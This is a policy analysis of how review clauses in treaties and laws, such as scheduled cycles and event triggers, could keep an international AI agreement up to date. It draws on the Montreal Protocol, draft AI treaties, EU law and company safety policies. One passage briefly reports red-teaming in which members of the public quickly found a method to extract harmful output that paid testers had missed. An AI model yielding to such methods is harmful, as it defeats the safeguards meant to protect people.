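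These cases suggest that attention helps most when people can see the harm and lawmakers have already worked on a response. They do not show how large the effect is, because oil spills and nuclear accidents differ in many other ways. In *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* (2019), Birkland and Kathryn Schwaeble describe focusing events as opening a "window of opportunity" for policy change, but note that these events work differently at different times and in different fields.

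### Laws with an expiry date

A legislature can also put a subject on its own future agenda by giving a law an end date. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, traces the practice in America to colonial times. By the mid-1770s, most colonial legislatures had a permanent committee that handled the renewal of expiring laws. The US Constitution limits army appropriations to two years. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit by arguing that Congress would have to reconsider the army in public at least that often, which would give opponents a regular chance to warn people.

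Gersen argues that expiry dates move some agenda control from the majority that passes a law to later majorities. Expiry dates also give lawmakers a set time to consider new information. Congress gave expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a three-month extension in late 2005 and renewed most of them in March 2006. But it let the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent.

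The political scientists Scott Adler and John Wilkerson argue in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012) that expiring laws supply much of Congress's agenda, because lawmakers expect voters to blame them if an important programme lapses. Unlike a disaster, an expiry date is known years ahead, so lawmakers can prepare for it.

It is less clear that the resulting decisions are better. Gersen considers Hamilton's view plausible but not obviously correct, since lawmakers might pass a temporary law more easily or examine it less carefully at renewal. Kysar (2011) goes further in *Lasting legislation*, arguing that expiry dates lack the benefits their supporters claim and damage the political process. The proposal model gives another reason for caution, because whoever drafts the renewal can demand a lot in return if letting the law lapse would be very harmful.

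A review date in a treaty is usually weaker than an expiry date in a law. A temporary law ends if Congress fails to renew it, but the NPT continues unchanged if a review conference fails. The 1995 conference was an exception because the parties had to decide how long to extend the treaty, and the treaty allowed them to do so by majority. Its conditions were closer to a legislature's than those of any other NPT review.

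Legislatures have other advantages. They sit for much of the year, so members can return to a bill after it fails. Their committees have permanent staff, and a majority can make law for people who opposed it. Most treaty conferences lack some or all of these advantages. The evidence from Congress therefore gives good reason to expect that a fixed date will put a subject on governments' agenda, but much less reason to expect them to reach a decision.

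Adding an expiry date to a treaty would not fully solve this. When renewal needs consensus, any one party can end the agreement by refusing. Permanent laws have the opposite problem. In 1789 the congressman Elbridge Gerry complained that the president or a single house could block the repeal of a tax law that had no end date. An expiry date therefore shifts the advantage from those who want to keep a rule to those who want to end it.

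### What would reach the agenda in AI

An AI agreement that relied on special meetings would probably spend too much of its time on incidents. Suppose such an agreement had existed in July 2026 and governments had called a meeting over the breach of Hugging Face. The meeting would have had a reasonably clear subject, which was how developers contain models during tests. The governments that called it would have had little reason to add AI's growing role in speeding up AI research, which was probably at least as important but had no specific victim or date. Governments that had just met might also have resisted meeting again soon.

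The first proposal would also have mattered. If the parties could vote, supporters of strict rules might have used the alarm over the breach to get stricter rules than most governments wanted. A state that wanted light rules could have kept them weaker than most wanted by calling the meeting first and proposing something modest. Either way, governments without their own specialists would have had a few weeks at most to work out what the draft meant.

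A scheduled review would be more likely than an event-triggered one to include problems that develop slowly, because its agenda can cover the whole agreement. But it could run out of time for an urgent problem. Suppose twelve parties hold a ten-day review with six hours of meetings a day and 20 subjects. If each party speaks for ten minutes on each subject, the opening statements take 40 of the 60 hours, leaving an average of one hour to negotiate each subject. The chair could give an urgent subject more time only by taking it from others, and the governments that care about those subjects would object.

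States without leading AI developers would have particular reason to object if event-triggered reviews replaced scheduled ones. They may want to discuss access to the technology or help with testing it, and a scheduled review gives them a regular opportunity to do so. It also gives them bargaining power, since the larger powers may need their agreement on other subjects. At an emergency meeting about one company's model, these states could comment on the incident but might have no chance to raise anything else.

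## What review rules do AI agreements and proposals contain?

No treaty limiting frontier AI development is in force. Researchers have drafted several that include review clauses. The first binding AI treaty that governments negotiated deals with human rights and does not yet have enough ratifications to take effect. European Union law and company policies already set review dates and triggers, though many apply to individual companies and models.

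### A draft treaty run by the United States and China

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus.

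Article XIV of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires the Council to convene a review conference three years after the agreement takes effect and every three years after that, with all parties invited. They chose a shorter interval than the NPT's five years because AI is prone to rapid shifts, and they think it may need to be shorter still. That seems right, given how quickly METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling.

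The conference could assess how the agreement was working, but only the Council could amend the text, and its amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed to them. Other parties could send recommendations, which the Council would have to consider but could reject. A government that wanted to leave over an amendment would have to give 12 months' notice and, within that time, surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

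Most adjustments would bypass the conference. Under Article III, a Coalition Technical Body proposes changes to definitions and safeguards, and either Council member can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them.

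If the technical body found that a new method had made training runs of 10²⁴ operations dangerous, the Director-General could cut the limit to 10²³ the same day. By comparison, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 81 days to reach a decision after the Douma attack. But the old limit would return a month later if either the United States or China objected. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could then reissue the change.

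Article XIII lets the technical body look for such problems by testing models trained within the limits, and use the results to judge whether the thresholds need to change. The tests could also show that a better prompting method had made an old model more capable. However, the article sets no schedule for testing and does not require anyone to call a meeting, whatever the results. Parties outside the Council might see only a summary.

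Those parties do have one fast procedure. Under Article XI, any party can raise a concern about how another is applying the agreement. The other party must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and respond within five days, after which the Council can step in. This procedure suits suspected cheating better than it suits an outdated rule, because every party may be complying with a threshold that no longer protects anyone.

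To keep the agreement responsive and flexible, Scher and colleagues limit the number of states that must agree to a change. This should work while the United States and China agree. If they disagree, either can stop any lasting change, and neither can by itself have the Council convene an early conference. According to the commentary on the draft, the agreement "would likely need to be updated" if a new approach to AI emerged that needed fewer specialised chips. Without an early conference, the next one could be almost three years away.

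### The version published with the book

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of the MIRI draft's wording but spreads power more widely. All parties would hold the same reviews every three years and also meet at least once a year, with one vote each. At the annual sessions, they could revise the treaty's annexes if the Executive Council recommended it. The Council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states.

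The Director-General would have the same 30-day emergency power, but neither the United States nor China could end a change by objecting to it. The Council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote, and a majority of those present and voting could keep the change. The quorum would be two thirds of the members. At a meeting of ten, six votes could therefore make a new threshold permanent even if the United States and China both voted against it. This avoids the deadlock that the MIRI draft allows, but it probably makes the treaty much harder for either country to accept.

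The parties could also hold "special sessions as required", but the text does not specify who decides when one is required. Its three governing bodies are modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it omits the Convention's one-third rule for calling a session. The omission may be an oversight, and adding a single sentence would fix it.

Under *Article XIV* of the book's treaty, any party can propose an amendment at any time, and the parties must formally consider it if one third of them support doing so. A minority could use this to raise a problem early, although it would need a solution ready. An amendment normally needs every party's acceptance, but if the Council recommends it, it passes unless any party rejects it within 90 days.

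### A yearly review of a computing cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed annual reviews two years before the MIRI draft. The treaty would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and require safeguards for those trained with more than 10²¹. Under Article III, the parties would review the ban's threshold one year after the treaty takes effect and at least once a year after that. Article X adds an annual conference on the whole treaty, which the parties could presumably hold at the same time as the threshold review.

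Better algorithms weaken any cap on computing power, and the effect compounds between reviews. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. After one year, a training run at the cap produces a model that would originally have needed three times the cap, and after three years, 27 times. Miotti expects the thresholds to come down over time for this reason.

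Annual meetings would help only if the parties could then change the threshold, and the treaty is vague about how they would do so. Neither review article contains a voting rule. Article VI would eventually transfer the power to adjust both thresholds to an international agency. The agency could also lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level and superintelligent AI safely. But the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create the agency, with no deadline.

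Miotti's proposal relies on communication in emergencies. National leaders would have a hotline, and governments would have to report dangerous development, new findings about dangerous capabilities and suspected violations. Each government would also have to test its plans for halting a dangerous training run. A party that learned of a breakthrough could warn the others within hours, but could not require them to meet before the next annual conference.

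### Ending the limits on a date or on a condition

A review clause sets when the parties look at the rules again. Finke considers the related question of when an agreement should relax its limits on training. He or she compares a fixed end date with conditions that the parties would have to meet first. The table gives the grades for four of the options.

| Limits relax when | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
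|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Safety research and social preparation have progressed enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| A party withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

A fixed date for ending or renewing the limits could come before the risks have fallen. Developers who expect the limits to end could spend the last years preparing to expand, and anyone who wanted to influence the renewal would know when to lobby.

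A safety condition could be hard to meet. In one of Finke's examples, developers would have to produce a capable model from which paid testers could not get harmful output. In the experiment Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people found such a method within five days.

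Finke ranks accuracy first and respect for sovereignty second, ahead of verifiability and precedent, and recommends a compromise in which the limits would apply at once for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed themselves to research before they knew which measures to adopt. Unlike that convention, Finke's proposal would restrict AI developers from the start.

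The proposal is also unclear about what happens if the parties cannot agree on an extension. Since the agreement is meant to end after five years, it would presumably lapse, which would favour any government that wanted the limits gone. Finke does not propose any review during the five years. A party that became worried or dissatisfied in the second year could withdraw on four months' notice, but it would have no right under the recommendation to call a meeting of the parties first.

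### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding treaty on AI. The treaty, adopted in May 2024, has no fixed review cycle. Article 23 requires the parties to "consult periodically" but does not define the period (Council of Europe, 2024). The organisation's Secretary General convenes the Conference of the Parties "whenever necessary", and must also convene it if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, requests it.

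One official can therefore call a meeting without a request from any government. The Committee of Ministers can also require a meeting, even though many of its members have not signed the convention. The article sets no deadline for opening the meeting. It lists technological developments and possible amendments among the subjects for consultation.

Amending the convention is much harder than calling a meeting. Under the text opened for signature in September 2024, the Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment and every party must then accept it (Council of Europe, 2024). The amendment takes effect on the thirtieth day after the last acceptance.

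The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The European Union, which is not a member state, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania's signature a month later brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, still listed only the EU as having ratified. Even if enough governments ratified in December, the convention would not enter into force until April 2027 because of the waiting period.

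If all 21 signatories joined, 11 could force a meeting. The EU would count as one of the 21, since none of its member states has signed separately.

The convention's scope also limits what an early meeting could do about frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use, so it would often not cover a new model still inside a company's data centre. The parties have agreed to exchange information on risks that arise in research, so they could at least discuss such a model.

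### Dates and alerts in European Union law

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, schedules reviews of the law and allows events to trigger a review of a particular model. Under Article 112, the European Commission checks once a year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must report on several parts of the Act, including the supervision system, by August 2028 and on the Act as a whole by August 2029. Both reports are then due every four years.

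For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act relies more on event triggers. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10²⁵ training operations or it becomes clear that it will. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then request information from the developer or evaluate the model.

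Several alerts about models below 10²⁵ would be a good reason for the Commission to lower that threshold, although an alert does not oblige it to reconsider the Act. The Commission can lower the threshold at any time through a simplified procedure called a delegated act. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. This procedure resembles the technical adjustment in the MIRI draft, except that no single government has a veto.

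The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines scheduled and event-triggered review. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to reassess their safety frameworks every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if they have reason to believe the framework has become inadequate. A serious incident or a material change in capabilities could be such a reason. They also agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Because the company is usually the first to judge whether an event calls for reassessment, the fixed dates are a useful safeguard in case it never decides that one does.

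### Company policies

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, combined scheduled and event-triggered review. It required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Doubling both the number of operations and the efficiency of the algorithms would therefore count as a fourfold increase.

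In October 2024 the company extended the three-month interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had two similar triggers, a sixfold increase in effective compute and three months of fine-tuning progress.

Anthropic no longer uses the fourfold test. The February 2026 version of its policy commits the company to risk reports every three to six months, and to further analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report. This trigger depends on a judgment about capability instead of a ratio of computing power. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year.

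A company can run such a system fairly easily because it holds the evidence, decides whether the event has happened and carries out the tests. Under a treaty, rival governments would have to share these tasks.

### Expert reports and the UN

Expert assessments can help governments notice that a rule is out of date, though they don't change rules themselves. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appears roughly once a year. Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and it came out in late January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The team issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report alone. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

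The United Nations has adopted a similar annual cycle. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. The panel writes one summary report a year for the Dialogue, and its co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for July 2026 in Geneva and 2027 in New York. Neither body can bind governments, and the panel cannot call an early meeting of the Dialogue.

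In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal, so it has no agreed review clause to compare with the others.

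### The review rules compared

| Text | Set interval | Early trigger | Who decides, and how | Can the parties force an early review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (draft) | Three years | Emergency technical changes by the Director-General, for 30 days | The Council (at first the United States and China), by consensus | No |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (draft) | One year for sessions, three for reviews | Special sessions "as required"; the same emergency changes | The Council by majority on technical changes; every party on amendments | Unclear |
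| Miotti (draft) | At most one year | None | The parties, with no voting rule; later an agency | No |
| Finke (recommendation) | Five years, then possibly two more | None, apart from withdrawal | The parties, by agreement | No |
| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | None | The Secretary General's judgment, or a request from the Committee of Ministers or a majority of parties | The Committee of Ministers and then every party, on amendments | Yes, by majority |
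| EU AI Act | One year for two lists, four for wider evaluations | Expert alerts and developers' notices, about models | The Commission; Parliament and the Council of the EU can block delegated acts | No |
| EU code of practice | 12 months for frameworks, six for reports on leading models | Signs that a framework or report is no longer adequate | The company, with the AI Office supervising | Not applicable |
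| Anthropic's policy | Three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model | The company | Not applicable |
| International AI Safety Report | About one year | Interim updates | The writing team; no power over rules | Not applicable |
| UN panel and Dialogue | One year | None | No binding decisions | No |

The MIRI draft, Miotti's treaty and Finke's recommendation give ordinary parties no way to force an early review. The book's treaty may give them one, depending on who can call a special session. None of these four proposals lists a test result, an incident or a breakthrough as grounds for convening all the parties. The Council of Europe convention is the only text in the table that clearly gives its parties the right to force a meeting.

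## Can a fixed cycle and event triggers be combined?

The Montreal Protocol has combined scheduled and event-triggered review for almost four decades. This 1987 treaty covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty's 198 parties have changed its limits many times as the science and the available substitutes changed. It is probably the best precedent for an AI agreement that combines both kinds of review, although it had advantages that AI lacks.

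### The rules of the Montreal Protocol

Since 1990 the parties have had to assess their controls at least every four years and convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. The largest panel, on technology and economics, has 19 members and more than 150 volunteer experts, according to *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. The treaty requires the parties to meet only at "regular intervals", but they meet every year, and held their 38th meeting in November 2026, in the treaty's 38th year.

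Any party can request an extraordinary meeting. *Article 11*, published by the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office that serves the parties), requires at least one third of the parties, now 66, to support the request within six months. The parties can also decide at a regular meeting to hold an extraordinary one. The article sets no deadline for opening an extraordinary meeting.

The parties to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) can act fastest by adjusting the limits on chemicals already listed. Under Article 2, an adjustment binds every party without ratification. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they cannot, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits normally take effect six months after the depositary notifies the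 parties. Adding a chemical requires an amendment to the treaty, which binds only the governments that ratify it.

The next table lists the main changes. HCFCs replace CFCs and do less damage to ozone. HFCs, a later replacement, do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases.

| Meeting | Main results | Adjustment in force | Amendment in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | Tighter limits; controls on ten more CFCs and two solvents; a fund for developing countries | 1991 | 1992 |
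| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Tighter limits; controls on HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide; a compliance committee | 1993 | 1994 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | Further changes to limits | 1996 | None |
| Montreal, September 1997 | Tighter limits; licences for imports and exports | 1998 | 1999 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | Controls on bromochloromethane; more controls on HCFCs | 2000 | 2002 |
| Montreal, September 2007 | Faster phase-out of HCFCs | 2008 | None |
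| Kigali, October 2016 | Gradual reduction of HFCs | None | 2019 |
| Quito, November 2018 | Revised limits on HCFCs | 2019 | None |

Every adjustment took effect in the year after its adoption, while the amendments took two or three years. Most of the dates come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*. The gap was widest between the last two changes in the table, with the Kigali amendment taking more than 26 months and the Quito adjustment just over seven. By November 2026, 22 parties had still not ratified the Kigali amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

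The changes made the treaty much stricter. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* describes the original aim as small reductions in CFC production. The adjusted text required developed countries to stop consuming the main CFCs from January 1996, seven years after the treaty took effect.

Even this procedure would be slow for AI. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. With yearly meetings, a decision would come between six and 18 months after a change in the technology, or 12 on average, even if someone proposed a response immediately. The decision would take legal effect about six months later, bringing the average total to about 18 months. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every four months. The notice rule appears to cover extraordinary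 meetings too, so calling one would not produce new binding limits much sooner.

### What the extraordinary meetings did

The parties adopted every change in the table at a regular meeting. They have held six extraordinary meetings, and the first and the latest both dealt with business left over from a regular one.

The first extraordinary meeting of the parties to the Montreal Protocol took place in March 2004, four months after the parties failed to settle several questions about methyl bromide. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2004) reports that representatives of 114 governments attended, and that the parties compromised by setting separate caps on the use and production of exempted methyl bromide. An Argentine official told Inter Press Service it would be hard not to see the result as a slowdown. Governments can use an early meeting to loosen rules as well as tighten them.

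The sixth extraordinary meeting, in July 2026, was about committee seats. In November 2025 the Eastern European states could not agree on a candidate for the compliance committee, and both Russia and Czechia nominated themselves, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The parties postponed the election to that meeting. Until then the committee could not meet, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026). By the time the meeting opened, the Eastern European states had agreed on Azerbaijan, and the parties finished in 50 minutes, as UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records.

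The two meetings let the parties return to a failed decision after four and eight months instead of a year, but neither was a response to a technical surprise. This is useful, but much less than supporters of event triggers usually hope for. At the 2026 meeting, the parties also avoided what would have been the treaty's first vote. They have therefore made all their adjustments by consensus, although their rules would have let them outvote an objector.

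### Seven years to agree on HFCs

Agreement on HFCs took years even though the parties met annually. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls in 2009, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition. In 2011, India, China, Argentina and others stopped the parties from discussing proposals in a contact group, an informal negotiating session (IISD, 2011). Opponents did so again in 2012, arguing that HFCs were outside the treaty's scope. By 2015 there were four rival proposals.

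The parties agreed to the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, after negotiating all night. HFC consumption was then growing by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). At that rate, consumption doubles in five to seven years.

More than nine years passed between the first proposal and the amendment's entry into force. A right to call early meetings would probably have changed little, because the parties already met every year and some did not want to discuss the subject. HFC use had grown largely because manufacturers had to replace the chemicals the treaty was phasing out. The parties might not have noticed this side effect so early if they had stopped meeting once CFCs were under control.

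### Which advantages AI lacks

Scientists can measure the controlled gases in the air regardless of who made them. They found that emissions of one, CFC-11, rose by about 30% in the early to mid-2010s, although governments had reported that production had ended. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* cites studies that traced about 60% of the increase to eastern China. But the Ozone Secretariat reports that at the November 2026 meeting, the parties still could not fully explain why observed emissions of another gas, HFC-23, differed from reported ones.

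AI has no equivalent of an air sample, so a trigger would depend much more on developers' reports and on inspections.

Substitutes also helped, though many came after the treaty. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had patented a process for making a leading alternative in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. Dugoua (2021) compared patents on CFC substitutes with patents on similar molecules unrelated to ozone. Few patents on substitutes existed before 1987, and the treaty appears to have increased them by about 400%. DuPont spent $500 million developing substitutes, by its own account in MIT Technology Review.

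It is harder to find a substitute for a dangerous AI capability than for a refrigerant. People who bought refrigerators did not care which gas cooled their food, but a company or an army may want exactly the capability that makes an AI dangerous. A narrower model could replace a general one for some uses, and a treaty might encourage developers to build such models, but this is a hope with little precedent.

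CFC production was also concentrated in a few companies. DuPont had about a quarter of the world market in the late 1970s. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers more profitable markets just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. Progress was slower on methyl bromide, where producers and American farm businesses opposed a ban.

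Few companies develop frontier AI, and even fewer make the most advanced chips. But most developers would not gain from a cap as DuPont gained from the end of CFCs, unless the cap held back their competitors more. The number of capable developers could also grow quickly if training a frontier model became cheaper.

### The average wait in a combined design

Suppose that a change in the technology has a probability p of leading to an early meeting, and that this meeting opens c months after the change. If there is no early meeting, the parties take up the change at the next scheduled review, after half the interval T on average. The average wait is then approximately

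p·c + (1 − p)·T/2

With p = 0.6, c = 3 months and T = 36 months, the average wait is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 18 = 9 months, compared with 18 months for the cycle alone. The table shows the average wait in months for other values of p, still with c = 3.

| p | One-year cycle | Three-year cycle | Five-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no trigger) | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 15 | 24.6 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 12 | 19.2 |
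| 0.6 | 4.2 | 9 | 13.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 6 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Under a three-year cycle, the average wait falls by 1.5 months for every ten percentage points added to p, the share of changes the trigger catches. To match the average wait under yearly meetings with no trigger, a three-year cycle needs a trigger that catches 80% of changes, and a five-year cycle needs one that catches about 89%. If drafters doubt that they can write such a trigger, they should shorten the cycle. With yearly meetings, a trigger saves at most three months on average, although that could still matter in an emergency.

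The average also depends on the convening time, c. If governments took all six months that the Montreal Protocol allows for collecting support, and the meeting opened three months later, c would be nine months. With p at 0.6 and a three-year cycle, the average would rise from 9 to 12.6 months.

The formula slightly overstates the wait, by about two days in the main example, because a scheduled review sometimes comes before the early meeting could open. A more serious problem is that nobody knows p in advance. The parties could estimate it later by counting, at each scheduled review, the changes that deserved an early meeting but did not produce one.

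The average also doesn't show how long the changes that the trigger misses wait for review. In the main example, these are 40% of all changes, and they wait 18 months on average and up to 36. If a trigger detects visible accidents but misses the gradual changes that do more harm, the average makes the design look better than it is.

### What a drafter has to choose

Drafters of a combined design have at least eight choices to make, and each one solves a problem at the price of another.

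| Choice | Failure it guards against | New failure it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between scheduled reviews | Gradual changes that never set off a trigger | A short interval wears out delegations; a long one leaves rules outdated |
| Request threshold | Frivolous or hostile requests | A bloc can prevent a meeting by not answering |
| Deadline for convening | Stalling after a valid request | Delegates arrive without evidence or instructions |
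| Limited agenda | Unrelated disputes | The parties have little to trade and may ignore a larger problem behind the event |
| Expert screening | False alarms | Delay, and disputes over who appoints the experts |
| Pause between requests | Repeated requests over the same complaint | A second real event goes unanswered during the pause |
| Decision rule | A vote prevents one party from blocking everything | Outvoted parties may leave or refuse to comply |
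| Default if the parties do not agree | Uncertainty about which rules apply after a failed meeting | Parties that like the default have no reason to compromise |

Some of the new failures have partial remedies. Technical officials could meet within two weeks and a full conference within three months, so that ministers would not have to decide before anyone understood the event. If the experts missed their deadline for screening a request, the request could go ahead automatically. During a pause, a request could still succeed if it met a higher threshold, such as support from two thirds of the parties. However, each remedy makes the text longer and gives a government that wants to avoid a meeting more wording to dispute.

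The default, which is what happens when the parties fail to agree on a change, probably deserves more attention than it usually gets. Under consensus it applies whenever a single party objects, so in practice it may affect the outcome more than the negotiations do. In most treaties the default is to keep the old rule. When the technology is moving fast, a party can therefore weaken the agreement by blocking every change and waiting.

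The Montreal Protocol partly avoids this because its limits tighten on dates agreed in advance. Developed countries had to cut their consumption of the main CFCs to 25% of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996. If a meeting in between had failed, the cuts would have continued.

An AI agreement could do something similar with a cap on training. A cap that fell each year as fast as algorithms improved would keep the permitted capability roughly constant. If a review failed, the cap would keep falling on schedule. But if algorithms improved more slowly than the parties expected, the cap would become stricter than they intended, and a party that preferred the stricter cap could block a correction.

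### A capability jump in month 14

Suppose twelve governments have an agreement that limits what AI models may do without special safeguards. In month 14, a developer finds a training method that makes its models far better at breaking into computer systems. The developer knows this at once, but the governments don't learn of it until month 16, when the company releases a model.

The table compares four designs. In the second and fourth designs, four of the twelve parties can call a meeting. They take a month to agree on a request, and the meeting opens a month after that. In the third and fourth, the developer must report any result above an agreed test score, and a meeting follows within a month.

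| Design | Meeting opens | Wait | If the early route fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year cycle | Month 60 | 46 months | No early route |
| One-third request only | Month 18 | 4 months | No meeting |
| Automatic trigger only | Month 15 | 1 month | No meeting |
| Combined, with a three-year cycle | Month 15, or month 18 on request | 1 or 4 months | Month 36, a wait of 22 months |

Under the five-year cycle, delegates would eventually have a thorough report on a model no longer in use. They could discuss the jump earlier at a preparatory meeting, but would probably leave decisions to the review.

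The automatic trigger is the fastest if the test covers the right skill and the developer reports honestly. If the test measures chemistry and biology but not hacking, nothing happens in month 14. The request route does not depend on the test, but four governments have to care enough to ask. If only three do, and there is no fixed cycle, they have no scheduled review to wait for.

In the combined design, each route covers some failures of the others. Suppose the automatic trigger works 40% of the time, a request succeeds in another 30% of cases, and the rest wait for the scheduled review. The average wait for a jump in month 14 is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 22, or 8.2 months. The cases that wait for the scheduled review account for 6.6 of those months.

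The meeting in month 15 would still be difficult because the developer might be the only one that understood the method, and its government could block a decision if the parties needed consensus. The parties could reasonably start with a temporary limit while experts prepared a report for a second meeting in month 18. If the agreement required a six-month pause between requests, the drafters would have to exempt this follow-up meeting. A different jump in month 19 could still fall within the pause, and governments would have to meet the higher threshold to respond before month 21.

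### Cost to small delegations

A small country cannot easily send specialists to every meeting. In July 2026, Seychelles sent three people to Bangkok to cover a working group, an extraordinary meeting and a session of the compliance committee within six days, according to Seychelles Nation's *Montreal Protocol meetings in Thailand* (2026). The parties to the Montreal Protocol had scheduled the extraordinary meeting for a week when many delegates would already be in Bangkok, but organisers could not do this for an emergency meeting.

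However, some small countries are wary of meeting less often. At the same working group, delegates considered holding the main meeting every two years, which would save an estimated $1.5 million to $1.7 million a year. India and 14 other countries, including Vanuatu, Grenada and Belize, feared this would lead to a backlog of decisions or more extraordinary meetings. They also thought that moving talks online would exclude some developing countries. In November the parties agreed only to a trial that shortens the 2027 working group from five days to four.

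The burden that extraordinary meetings place on small governments is a good argument for keeping a regular cycle. A small government can budget for a meeting on a known date and share the preparation with its neighbours, but it has little chance to do either with a month's notice. Paying for delegates' travel would help in part, but it would not give a ministry of three people the expertise to judge a new AI model, so the agreement would also need independent experts whose advice every party could use.

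### Constant renegotiation and commitment

If governments can change the limits every year, companies may hesitate to invest in complying with them, and some may lobby for weaker limits instead. For example, the review of methyl bromide exemptions slowed the chemical's phase-out.

The evidence from CFCs is more encouraging. The parties changed the limits in 1990 and again in 1992, and companies still spent heavily on substitutes. The direction of the changes probably mattered more than their number, since a company that expects stricter limits has a reason to prepare early. An adjustment also changes only the limits on chemicals already listed, so the parties did not reopen the whole treaty each time.

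Drafters could protect commitment further by requiring a larger majority to loosen a limit than to tighten one. But governments would then be more cautious about tightening limits, because they could not easily undo a mistake. This would be a particular problem in AI, where the parties would often have to act on weak evidence.

### Waiting for the next meeting

Another concern is that regular meetings make it easy to postpone decisions. The parties to the Montreal Protocol do this often. In November 2026 they could not agree on measures against illegal trade and left the subject for the next year. In July, Lesotho had withdrawn a request for a study of nitrous oxide, saying that it might raise the matter again at a later meeting. Lesotho describes the gas as the last ozone-depleting substance that the treaty does not control.

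Postponement causes a shorter delay when the next meeting is only a year away, but that may lead governments to postpone more often. Three postponements under a yearly cycle add up to a three-year delay, compared with five years for a single postponement under a five-year cycle. An event trigger could add to the problem if governments ignored gradual changes, assuming that someone would call a meeting when things became serious.

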